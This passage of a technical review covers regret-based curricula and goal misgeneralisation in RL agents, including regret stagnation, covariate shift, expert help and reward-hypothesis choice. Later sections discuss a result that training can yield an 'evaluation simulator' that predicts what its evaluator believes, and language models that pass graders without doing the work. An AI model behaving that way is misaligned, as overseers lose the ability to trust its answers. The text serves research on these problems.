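The experiments give fairly strong evidence that regret-based selection can correct an agent's goal in these environments. The agents kept their skills when they pursued the wrong goal, the curricula selected more levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and ACCEL usually did better when its edits could make more copies of those levels. The result also held for two quite different proxies, a place and an object.

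It is less clear how much of this would carry over to larger environments. The mouse sees every wall and object in a 13 × 13 grid, and nothing in the game is random once the level is set. Exact regret is unavailable in most games, and estimated regret failed in the one environment where the task had several stages. Three to eight training runs per setting are enough to show large differences but too few to locate the thresholds precisely, especially in the dish environment, which had only three.

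All the experiments also come from one team, which designed the environments to show the failure. Independent replication would take fairly little computing time. The main experiments used about 1,200 hours on single A100 graphics processors, and the additional ones used about 2,700 more. Replications could use *jaxgmg*, a public code library with environments and baseline training methods for studying goal misgeneralisation, although its documentation describes it as unfinished research code.

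A limited search for work published up to October 2026 found no replication or direct extension. In the closest study from 2026, Brown and Young fixed each agent's training tasks in advance, so they did not test adaptive curricula.

Their finding that early preferences often persist suggests that timing may matter. A curriculum that finds distinguishing levels early might prevent the mouse from learning to prefer the corner, whereas one that finds them late may have to undo that preference. The shares that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report are averages over whole runs, so they don't show how much the timing mattered.

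## When the adaptive curriculum itself stalls or misleads training

ACCEL with exact regret corrected the mouse's goal, but the mouse could see the whole maze, nothing happened at random, and the generator of the test mazes also supplied some of the training mazes. Without these conditions, a curriculum can go wrong even if it measures regret perfectly. It may keep choosing levels where no agent could do better, change how often chance events occur, or drift towards levels that never come up in deployment. Long training on a changing mix of levels may also leave the network less able to learn.

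### Regret that no policy can remove

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in two levels that look identical. The reward is on the left in the first level and on the right in the second. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives 0. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first level and p in the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the agent minimises its worst-case regret by choosing each direction with equal probability, which gives a regret of 0.5 in both levels.

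The agent might also face a maze that it can recognise, where the best return is 0.4 and the agent gets 0. Its regret there is 0.4, and practice could remove all of it. An adversary that maximises regret will still choose the junctions. The agent's largest regret is 0.5 whether or not it learns the maze, so learning it does not improve the minimax objective. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so training stalls.

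In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation. It could also leave a wrong goal uncorrected. If the neglected maze were the one where the cheese was not in the corner, the agent could keep running to the corner while the curriculum kept giving it coin tosses.

### Theorem 3: the guarantee with partial observation

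Theorem 2 relied on a policy that is optimal in every level at once, which an agent at the junctions can't have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider only the set Φ of policies that the agent can carry out given what it observes. A policy in Φ must act the same way in situations that look the same. The regret G_Φ(π; θ) compares π with the best policy in Φ for level θ, and G_Φ(π; Λ) is its average over a distribution Λ.

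The irreducible regret of a distribution is the lowest average regret that any policy in Φ can achieve on it:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Phi} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda)$$

It is 0.5 for an equal mix of the two junctions and 0 for the maze alone. The irreducible regret gap compares the smallest achievable maximum regret with the irreducible regret in deployment:

$$g(\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) = \min_{\pi\in\Phi}\max_{\Lambda} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda) - \min_{\pi\in\Phi} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})$$

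By Theorem 3, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return in deployment within ε + g of the best policy's return in Φ. As in the proof of Theorem 2, the policy's regret in deployment is at most ε plus the first term of g. Part of this regret is irreducible, and even the best policy in Φ has it. Subtracting that part leaves the policy's shortfall against the best policy, which is at most ε + g.

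The gap depends on which levels the agent meets after training:

| Levels in deployment | Irreducible regret | Gap g |
|---|---|---|
| The two junctions, equally often | 0.5 | 0 |
| Junctions half the time, the maze half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The maze only | 0 | 0.5 |

The guarantee is useless in the last row. The best return in the maze is 0.4, so an agent that gets 0 is already within 0.5 of the best.

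### Solving the game again without the stuck levels

Beukman and colleagues propose solving the minimax regret game several times. After each round, they remove the levels the adversary was using and freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in them. The adversary then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the agent may change only what it does in new situations. Once this process has covered all levels, they call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

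In the example, the agent first learns to choose each direction at the junctions with equal probability. Once the junction levels are removed, the adversary can choose only the maze, and the agent learns to solve it. Its largest regret is still 0.5, but its regret in the maze falls from 0.4 to 0. Beukman and colleagues prove that, in general, each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels already removed and never raises the largest regret among the others.

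Freezing limits the agent if a later level initially looks like a junction. The agent must then choose a direction at random there too, even if turning left is correct in all the remaining levels. The method therefore guarantees the best result only among policies that keep the earlier behaviour.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), uses a separate level buffer for each round:

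```
for each round:
    start an empty level buffer
    for a fixed number of steps:
        run robust prioritised level replay, but reject levels that
            the agent can't tell apart from those in earlier buffers
        update the policy only on parts of an episode that could not
            have occurred in earlier buffers' levels
```

In theory, each round ends when the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, and the rounds continue until they have covered every level. In practice, Beukman and colleagues fixed the length of each round and ran only a few rounds, such as four.

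One experiment with ReMiDi uses a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1. The adversary can show the agent which lever is correct or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the reward by 10. When the answer is hidden, random guessing averages about −9.7 against a best possible 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust replay with exact regret therefore trained almost entirely on hidden answers. Its agent and ReMiDi's both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate. ReMiDi's agent also chose correctly every time the answer was visible, while the robust replay agent did not learn to use the visible answer.

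The same pattern appeared with simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk while the simulator distorted its movements. In others it had to guess an arbitrary action, and the episode then ended with a large reward or penalty. The table gives each method's average return for ordinary walking over ten runs.

| Robot | Robust replay with exact regret | Lowest-return levels | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
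| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

In mazes, too, when the adversary could offer junctions of this kind, robust replay trained almost exclusively on levels where the agent could only guess, and ReMiDi's agents solved more of the ordinary test mazes. The effect was less severe when the adversary could blindfold the agent. Robust replay then trained almost only on blindfolded levels, but its agents still solved many test mazes without the blindfold.

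Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have a lot of irreducible regret. They say such regret has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well in every level. Current regret estimates are also too inaccurate to consistently identify the levels with the highest true regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their environments, but a large game would require a learned model to predict it.

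### When the curriculum changes the odds

The agent at the junction could rely on the two levels being equally likely, but in many tasks the odds are uneven and the best action depends on them. A curriculum that selects some levels more often than others changes those odds. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this change curriculum-induced covariate shift.

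They demonstrate it with a task based on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open, and in the last room it eats either an apple or a banana. One of the two is correct in each level, but the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and pays 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and pays 10. If a curriculum happened to raise the apple's share to 90%, the better choice would change:

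| Levels where the apple is correct | Average for always eating the apple | Average for always eating the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in deployment | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 90%, an invented curriculum | 2.7 | 1.0 |

An agent that learned from the second row would eat the apple and earn 2.1 in deployment instead of 3.0. The choices break even when the apple is correct in 10/13 of levels (about 77%), so a fairly small shift in that proportion is enough to change which one earns more.

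Selecting levels for high regret tends to produce such shifts. If the agent always eats the banana, it has regret only in apple levels, so the curriculum selects those. Once the agent switches to the apple, its regret is 10 in each banana level, and the curriculum returns to banana levels. Jiang and colleagues saw the share of apple levels vary much more under robust replay than under methods that kept it at 70%.

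Even if the swings died out, the agent would end up with the wrong policy. To minimise its largest regret, it would eat the banana with probability 10/13, which gives a regret of about 2.31 in both kinds of level. With the true odds, this policy earns about 2.79 on average, 0.21 less than always eating the banana. Theorem 3 gives the same gap, because the irreducible regret in deployment is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and 2.31 − 2.1 = 0.21.

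Changing how often levels appear does no harm when the agent can work out the relevant facts before it acts, as long as every level in deployment can also occur in training. A curriculum can therefore show the mouse far more displaced cheese than it will meet later without misleading it. But if the mouse could see only the squares around it, and the cheese were in the corner in 99% of deployment levels, it would make sense to look there first. A curriculum that displaced the cheese half the time might then teach the mouse to waste time searching elsewhere.

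### Real odds for simulated outcomes

The simplest fix is to stop the curriculum from controlling the hidden fact. In the fruit task, the curriculum can choose the rooms while the simulator draws the correct fruit at 70 to 30 odds in every level. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Its agents solved levels with more rooms than agents trained with the other methods. Domain randomisation used the right odds but reached an average return of only about 1.0, because its agents struggled to get through the rooms. Ordinary robust replay did worst.

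Naive grounding is less useful when the agent needs practice with the rare outcome. Jiang and colleagues' second task is a car-racing game with black ice that the agent can't see. Each section of track is icy with a probability that varies from track to track but averages about 6%. The agent gets little practice on ice at this natural rate, but if the curriculum adds more, the agent may learn to drive too slowly on dry roads.

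Their method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum choose the situations in which the car practises but uses the real odds for what happens next:

```
draw a high-regret level from the buffer
at each step of the episode:
    work out how likely each possible hidden state is, given the
        agent's observations so far and the real odds
    draw one of these hidden states
    simulate the agent's chosen action in it
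    use the simulated reward and next state to update the policy
```

The method still uses the agent's experience during the episode. Jiang and colleagues describe the natural variation in q by a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16. If four of the first ten sections are icy, Bayes' rule updates the distribution to Beta(5, 21), with a mean of 5/26. The simulation then makes about 19% of the remaining sections icy on average, even if the curriculum had chosen a track with 40% ice. In the fruit task, nothing the agent sees reveals the correct fruit, so the method draws it at the original 70 to 30 ratio and is identical to naive grounding.

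Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium, the policy is near-optimal under the true probabilities in the situations that arise in every level, including rare ones. Training directly on the deployment distribution would guarantee near-optimal performance only on average.

After training, they tested the cars on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

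| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, about 6% | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's advantage at 40% ice or more was statistically significant, and it lost almost no performance under natural conditions. Robust replay did worst in every row. It showed the car less ice than domain randomisation did, so it did not produce the timid driver expected from the argument about added ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on dry tracks because faster driving earns more reward there, which leaves more to lose. A designer may therefore be unable to predict whether a curriculum will make a condition such as ice more or less common.

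SAMPLR needs the true odds and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the racing experiments, a second copy of the simulator calculated exactly which hidden states were possible. In most real tasks, a designer would have to estimate the odds from data, which may be scarce for the rare events that matter most.

### Keeping generated levels close to a reference set

SAMPLR corrects the relative probabilities of levels that occur in both training and deployment, but a generator can also build levels that have little to do with the intended task. In an example from *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024), an agent sees only the squares next to it and has to find a goal at the end of a trail of blue tiles. If a generator placed the blue tiles at random, following them would no longer help, and an agent trained on such levels would have no reason to learn to follow the trail.

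Training only on a small set of real levels has the opposite problem, because the agent may recognise each level and memorise its solution. Garcin and colleagues use a known bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between average returns on training levels and on new levels from the same source:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)}$$

Here D limits the size of possible returns and |L| is the number of training levels. The mutual information I(L; π) measures how much the agent's actions reveal about which level it is in. With ten times as many levels and the same mutual information, the bound falls by about two thirds.

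To test whether agents generalise worse when their networks encode which training level they are in, researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. A linear classifier then tried to identify the current level from the network's internal activity. It succeeded 49% of the time when the training levels were equally likely and 35% of the time with prioritised level replay, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and methods, the estimated mutual information between internal activity and level identity had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap.

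According to Garcin and colleagues, replay has this effect because it selects levels with high prediction errors. To predict returns perfectly in every training level, the critic must recognise each one, so a low error is a sign that the network has begun to memorise the level. But hiding the level's identity is not enough to make an agent perform well. When Garcin and colleagues chose levels specifically to lower the mutual information, the classifier's success fell to 19% and the gap shrank further, but test scores were the worst of all the methods because the agents had also learned less in training.

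Garcin and colleagues' method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), tries to add realistic levels to a starting set drawn from the target distribution. It trains a generative model on the starting set, uses the model to produce similar levels, and applies an adaptive curriculum to both sets. In a grid-world task, DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels, and two to three times as much on harder versions. The researchers designed the task to show the conflict between avoiding memorisation and keeping training levels close to the target distribution, so gains elsewhere may be smaller.

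This repair can make it harder to find levels that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. If every reference maze has the cheese in the corner, a good generative model will always put it there. A reference set therefore helps the agent learn the intended goal only if it includes some of the unusual situations from deployment.

### Whether the two players settle down

The swings between apples and bananas show that the agent and the adversary may never reach the equilibrium that the guarantees assume. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* proves a form of convergence for a version of the game.

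The adversary in this version is much simpler than PAIRED's generator. It works with a fixed list of levels and directly adjusts a probability y_i for each. If s_i is the agent's regret in level i, the adversary maximises

$$\sum_i y_i s_i - \kappa\sum_i y_i\log y_i$$

The second part, an entropy bonus, rewards spreading the probability over many levels, and κ sets its strength. Without the bonus, the adversary could put everything on the single level with the highest regret and then jump to another one after the next update. With it, there is exactly one best set of probabilities for any given regrets, and this set changes smoothly as the agent learns. The training loop, called NCC, is short:

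```
start with equal probabilities for all levels
repeat:
    draw training levels according to the probabilities
    score the agent on every level in the list
    take a small step to improve the policy
    take a larger step to improve the adversary's probabilities
```

The adversary's larger steps let it keep up with the agent, and the proof depends on this difference in speed.

The entropy bonus also affects the example with the two junctions and the maze, where the regrets are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The adversary's best probabilities are proportional to exp(s_i/κ). With κ = 0.1, the maze gets about 16% of training, which is enough for the agent to start learning it. With κ = 0.01, it gets about 0.002%. Beukman and colleagues accept that a stronger entropy bonus would help with stagnation, but point out that the curriculum would still spend much of its time on levels from which the agent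 can learn nothing more.

The proof shows that at some point in training, neither player can improve much by a small change to its own parameters. This is weaker than the condition in Theorem 2, which requires regret to be low everywhere. A mouse that runs to the corner and almost never reaches distant cheese gets little signal from small changes to its policy, so it might satisfy the convergence condition while still pursuing the wrong goal.

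The proof also assumes a fixed list of levels, some randomness in every action and a minimum probability for every level. It covers scores that rise exactly as the agent's return falls, such as true regret, but not learnability. The practical version of NCC departs from some of these assumptions because this gave better results. This version beat earlier methods in two of three environments, but those results don't test the conditions of the proof.

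### Networks that become harder to train

A well-chosen level helps little if the network can no longer learn from it. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examines this possibility in Kinetix, a collection of physics tasks whose levels combine shapes, joints and thrusters. Most of its experiments use two billion steps of play and five runs per method.

Prioritised level replay earned higher returns than domain randomisation, but its networks showed several signs of training problems. Their gradients were larger, they represented different situations more similarly, and the critic was worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out. In the largest levels, the curriculum kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and had low learnability.

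This looks like regret stagnation, but the network may have lost some of its ability to learn, in which case the regret may still be reducible. To test this, the researchers kept the curriculum's rule the same and changed only how the network learned. One change, weight clipping, sets a hard limit on the size of the network's parameters. The other, HL-Gauss, has the critic predict probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to large errors.

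Together, the two changes raised solve rates and returns at all three level sizes. The agents had therefore not already reached the best possible performance in these levels, so at least some of their regret was removable. In the largest levels, weight clipping accounted for most of the gain, and adding HL-Gauss brought no clear further improvement.

The modified agent also kept improving when the researchers extended training on the small levels from two to five billion steps, while the unmodified agent's return declined. In a separate test, they trained agents on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. The unmodified agent lost much of the skill it had gained on medium levels, more than the modified agent did.

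Changing the network also changed the curriculum, even though the rule for choosing levels stayed the same. Replay scores depend on the critic's errors, so a network with a better critic produces different scores and may train on different levels. A comparison between two curricula may therefore partly measure how much each one's network has degraded during training.

The same changes improved results for ACCEL, SFL and domain randomisation. Since domain randomisation doesn't adapt its levels, some of the problem probably comes from long training with PPO rather than from a changing level distribution. The study does not show that adaptive replay causes the damage, or that any one of the warning signs causes the poor performance. It covered one family of environments and one learning algorithm, and it measured how well agents solved tasks, not whether they had learned the intended goal.

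## When the deciding cases cannot be trained on

A regret-based curriculum corrects the mouse's goal by training it in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner and the reward favours the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once an algorithm has found them, and that the reward is reliable in those levels.

They defend the first assumption by noting that simulators and learned models that generate environments together cover a very wide range of situations. But if every available maze has its cheese in the corner, the curriculum can't select mazes that would correct the wrong goal. This is why, at α = 0, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal only when its edits could move the cheese.

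### A curriculum that amplifies a wrong reward

The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing, because designers mostly test a reward in common situations. Suppose a programmer has only seen mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner, and writes code that gives a reward of 1 when the mouse enters that square. The code is wrong in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The table shows the regret that an algorithm would calculate from these rewards.

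| Mouse | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Goes to the corner | 0 | 0 |

If displaced cheese appears in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that goes to the cheese loses only about 0.001 on average under a fixed distribution, so training might not change its behaviour. A regret-based curriculum would find those rare mazes and replay them. If they made up half of each batch, the same mouse would lose about 0.5 on average and would soon learn to go to the corner. Theorem 2 still holds, but its guarantee of low regret applies to the reward as written, which differs from what the programmer intended. A fixed distribution gives rare levels little weight, so a wrong goal can survive training, but a reward error confined to rare levels also does less damage.

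A different fault would waste training instead. Suppose the code never registers cheese outside the corner, so mazes with cheese elsewhere give no reward. Regret calculated by a solver that works out the best return from the maze layout would still be about 0.98, however the mouse behaved, and the curriculum would replay these mazes indefinitely. An estimate based on the highest return seen so far would be 0, so the curriculum would drop them. With this fault, the solver that did best in the experiments would do worse than the cruder estimate.

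Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. Some earlier researchers had tried to get the missing information from a person or another agent.

### Asking an expert for help

An agent that can't train in the deciding levels might still notice, once deployed, that something is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and another with the coin in random places. The second agent stood in for a human expert, and whenever the first asked for help, the second chose the first agent's action for that one step. They ran each method on 1,000 levels with randomly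 placed coins.

In the simplest methods, the agent asks for help when it is unsure what to do. For example, it might ask when the probability of its most likely action is lower than it was in 80% of training steps. The researchers tried five such measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the action probabilities. With each measure, the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked for help. No measure was clearly better than the others.

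However, the agent rarely asked for help when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked at the wall on the far right, where the coin had been in training, and by then it had usually run past the coin. In CoinRun this only wastes time, but in a task where a mistake can't be undone, help would come too late.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unusual observations directly. Their detector, Deep-SVDD, is a network trained to fit the smallest possible sphere around its representations of the training observations. It scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. The detector worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

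An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty and about as well as the best detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. If the agent asks on 10% of steps, for instance, the chance of at least one request in any given ten steps is about 65%. The benefit therefore came largely from having an expert take some of the actions, and the agent's own signals were of little use for telling when it needed one.

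The study measures how much help the agent uses as the share of steps on which it asks. It doesn't subtract a penalty for asking from the reward, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. A supervisor would probably find it tiring to take over for single steps throughout an episode. The agent also learns nothing from the answers, so it would need the same help in the next level. The expert in this experiment had trained on displaced coins, so the method still required access to the deciding levels. A human expert would remove that requirement if they could recognise the right action.

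To find out how much the timing of expert help could improve, the researchers trained controllers on the test levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. These controllers did much better than every other method, and better than the expert alone. One controller, which received the raw image, handed control to the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another, which received only the agent's internal features, did so on 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without. It tended to hand over control near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

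Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin. This is plausible, because an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level doesn't need to detect it. But the evidence is indirect. The second controller may have relied on ledges because they worked well enough, even if the features contained some information about the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test.

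### Letting a person choose between reward hypotheses

If the training levels fit two different rewards, an algorithm could construct both and ask a person which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It needs levels with displaced coins, but no reward from them:

1. An agent trains with the coin at the far right, and the algorithm records which situations earned a reward.
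2. The agent explores 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly moving right, and stores images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward.
3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces two possible rewards. In this experiment, one was for reaching the right-hand end and the other was for getting the coin.
4. A person sees an image that scores highly under each reward and chooses one.
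5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen reward.

A cautious version leaves out the person and trains on the average of the two rewards. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mover | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

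The standard agent beat the random mover by only 3.63 percentage points, but ACE with a person's choice beat the random mover by 16.20. The recorded episodes also suggest that the agent's goal had changed. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the figures don't show whether it usually failed to look for the coin or died on the way. It had also practised for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, which the standard agent had not. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice with the reward for reaching the end, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report one. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check how it produced those two hypotheses.

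A single choice was enough because there were only two candidate rewards and one of them was correct. A larger environment might have many plausible rewards, and the algorithm might not produce the right one. The person choosing also has to tell the rewards apart from a few images. Averaging the rewards removes the need to choose, but it works best when the agent can satisfy both. In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse trained on the average would go to whichever was closer.

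ACE relaxes the assumption about reward, because nobody has to write a correct reward for the new levels in advance. But it still needs access to levels where the coin is somewhere else.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Another possibility is to predict which goal an agent will learn and choose the training accordingly. Experiments by Brown and Young show how well this can work in a simple setting. They trained 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 then trained on a second. Training on each object lasted three million steps. Afterwards, each agent played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

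Features differed a lot in how strongly they attracted the agents. The cross shape had the most influence and the colour black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents usually preferred shape over colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, whereas one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things.

Brown and Young's predictive model, latent policy gradients, gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. If two objects have total values v_A and v_B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

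$$\frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. In the model, training on an object raises its value until that value reaches a fixed target. The increase is divided among the object's features, with more going to those that are easier to learn. Some of it can also go to other features that the network tends to confuse with the object's own.

A simplified version with a target of 1, equally easy features and no spillover shows why the order of training can matter:

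| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already seeks red objects, so a red diamond starts with half of its target value. Only the other half remains to be learned, and red gets part of that too. The diamond shape ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone. If the second object had been a blue diamond, nothing would have carried over and the order of training would have made no difference.

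The real agents followed this pattern. Reversing the stages often changed the agents' preferences noticeably when the objects shared a feature, but not when they shared none. Some training curves showed no drop in reward when the object changed, because the agent already valued a feature of the new one. A smooth transition can therefore mean that the agent is still relying on an old goal.

To test the model, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents. The table shows the model's prediction error for agents left out of the fitting, and for two-stage agents when the model was fitted only to single-stage ones.

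| Predictor | Agents left out | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All stages treated as simultaneous | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No spillover between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last training stage alone poorly predicted what an agent would pursue, so the earlier stages mattered. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error on held-out agents by only 0.002, less than the standard error of about 0.003.

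A designer could use such a model to choose training stages that make the intended feature more attractive. But Brown and Young could fit theirs only because they had watched many agents choose between two objects in levels that reveal the agent's goal. A designer who can build such levels for testing can usually train on them too. The method would be more useful if a model fitted in one environment also worked in another, which nobody has shown yet.

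### Agents that learn to predict their evaluator

In these experiments, somebody could always tell whether the agent had reached the right object. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the problem of training a system to answer questions honestly when the evaluator may not know the answer. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable.

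Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct. The engineer checks each answer, and every check in training is right. Write Y for the true answer, E for what the engineer believes and D for the system's answer. The reward is 1 when D = E. Because E = Y throughout training, two goals fit the reward equally well:

- give the true answer (D = Y);
- give the answer the engineer would give (D = E).

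The two goals lead to different answers only when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A system with the second goal, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, would then say the code is correct.

They describe a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies on every distribution available for training. This is slightly stricter than α = 0, which requires only that policies optimal for the proxy are also optimal for the true goal. Their general result is that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof is much the same as that of Theorem 1 with α = ε = 0, because an agent that is optimal for the proxy everywhere is also optimal for the true goal in training.

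Evaluator mistakes during training make the problem worse if the system can learn to predict them, because an evaluation simulator can then outscore an honest system. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which appears in 1% of the training examples. An honest system that spots the bug scores 99%, while an evaluation simulator scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every system that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

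A regret-based curriculum would count the honest system's 1% loss as regret and select more examples with that bug. As with the faulty mouse reward, this would increase the share of training examples where the feedback is wrong.

### How far the impossibility result carries

Both results assume that training finds an exactly optimal system. Approximate training could still produce an honest system that loses 1%, just as it could produce a mouse with the wrong goal when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare. If predictable mistakes are rare, the guarantee that they produce an evaluation simulator is therefore weaker in practice.

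That guarantee also assumes that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. The assumption may be reasonable for a system that only answers questions, but it excludes a mouse whose moves change what it sees next. The result about ambiguous environments doesn't need this assumption, so it applies to a mouse trained only with cheese in the corner.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning to both, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, so a method that fails under them is unlikely to work without them.

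The most important condition is that training is indifferent between systems that do equally well. The paper's abstract says that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty, but the formal theorem covers only indifferent strategies. Real training has inductive biases and may strongly favour one of the two goals. The definition partly allows for this, because a strategy counts as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either system. An inductive bias towards honesty would therefore give them certainty only if they knew about it. Studies like Brown and Young's are one way to learn about such biases, though so far only for coloured shapes in small mazes.

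The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't give the probability of ending up with an evaluation simulator. That probability could be high or very low, depending on which goal is easier to learn. Predicting the engineer may be harder than judging the code, since it requires a model of what the engineer overlooks, but it may be easier if the engineer relies on a few simple checks.

Asking an expert or choosing between reward hypotheses wouldn't help with the subtle bug if the person consulted were the same engineer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which try to read what a network represents from its internal activity, for feedback that doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgement. This could work if the system represents the bug internally but reports something else. If it has learned to ignore such bugs, as the CoinRun agent may have learned to ignore the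 coin, its internal activity won't contain the answer either.

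## Task selection in the reinforcement learning of language models

Developers of language models also have to choose which tasks to train on. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining, and then usually learns from example answers before reinforcement learning begins. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt, such as a maths question or a request to repair a program, and writes a response. A grader then gives the response a reward. The grader may be a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, or another model that scores the response against a list of criteria.

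### Prompts and graders in place of mazes

A prompt, together with any tools and files the model can use, corresponds to a level, and the mix of prompts is the level distribution. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent for an airline, and nearly all the customers who ask for a cancellation in training are entitled to one. The agent could learn to follow the airline's rules or to cancel whenever someone asks, and these two behaviours differ only when a customer who isn't entitled to cancel asks to do so.

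The comparison with mazes is loose, partly because the mouse starts with a random network, while a language model has already learned many behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a behavioural selection model that takes this into account. It predicts which patterns of reasoning survive training based on how likely they were beforehand and how well the behaviour they cause is rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also analyses how a model's starting point affects the outcome, including rich-get-richer effects. A language model may therefore acquire a wrong goal in pretraining, and later training may only make it more common.

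Graders can also be wrong, whereas the maze experiments assumed a correct reward. A faulty test may reject a working program, or the model may find a way to pass without doing the work. Misbehaviour after training can therefore occur either because training included too few tasks that distinguish the goals or because the grader rewarded the misbehaviour.

### Questions that teach the model nothing

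Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that works without a critic. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the group's average μ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

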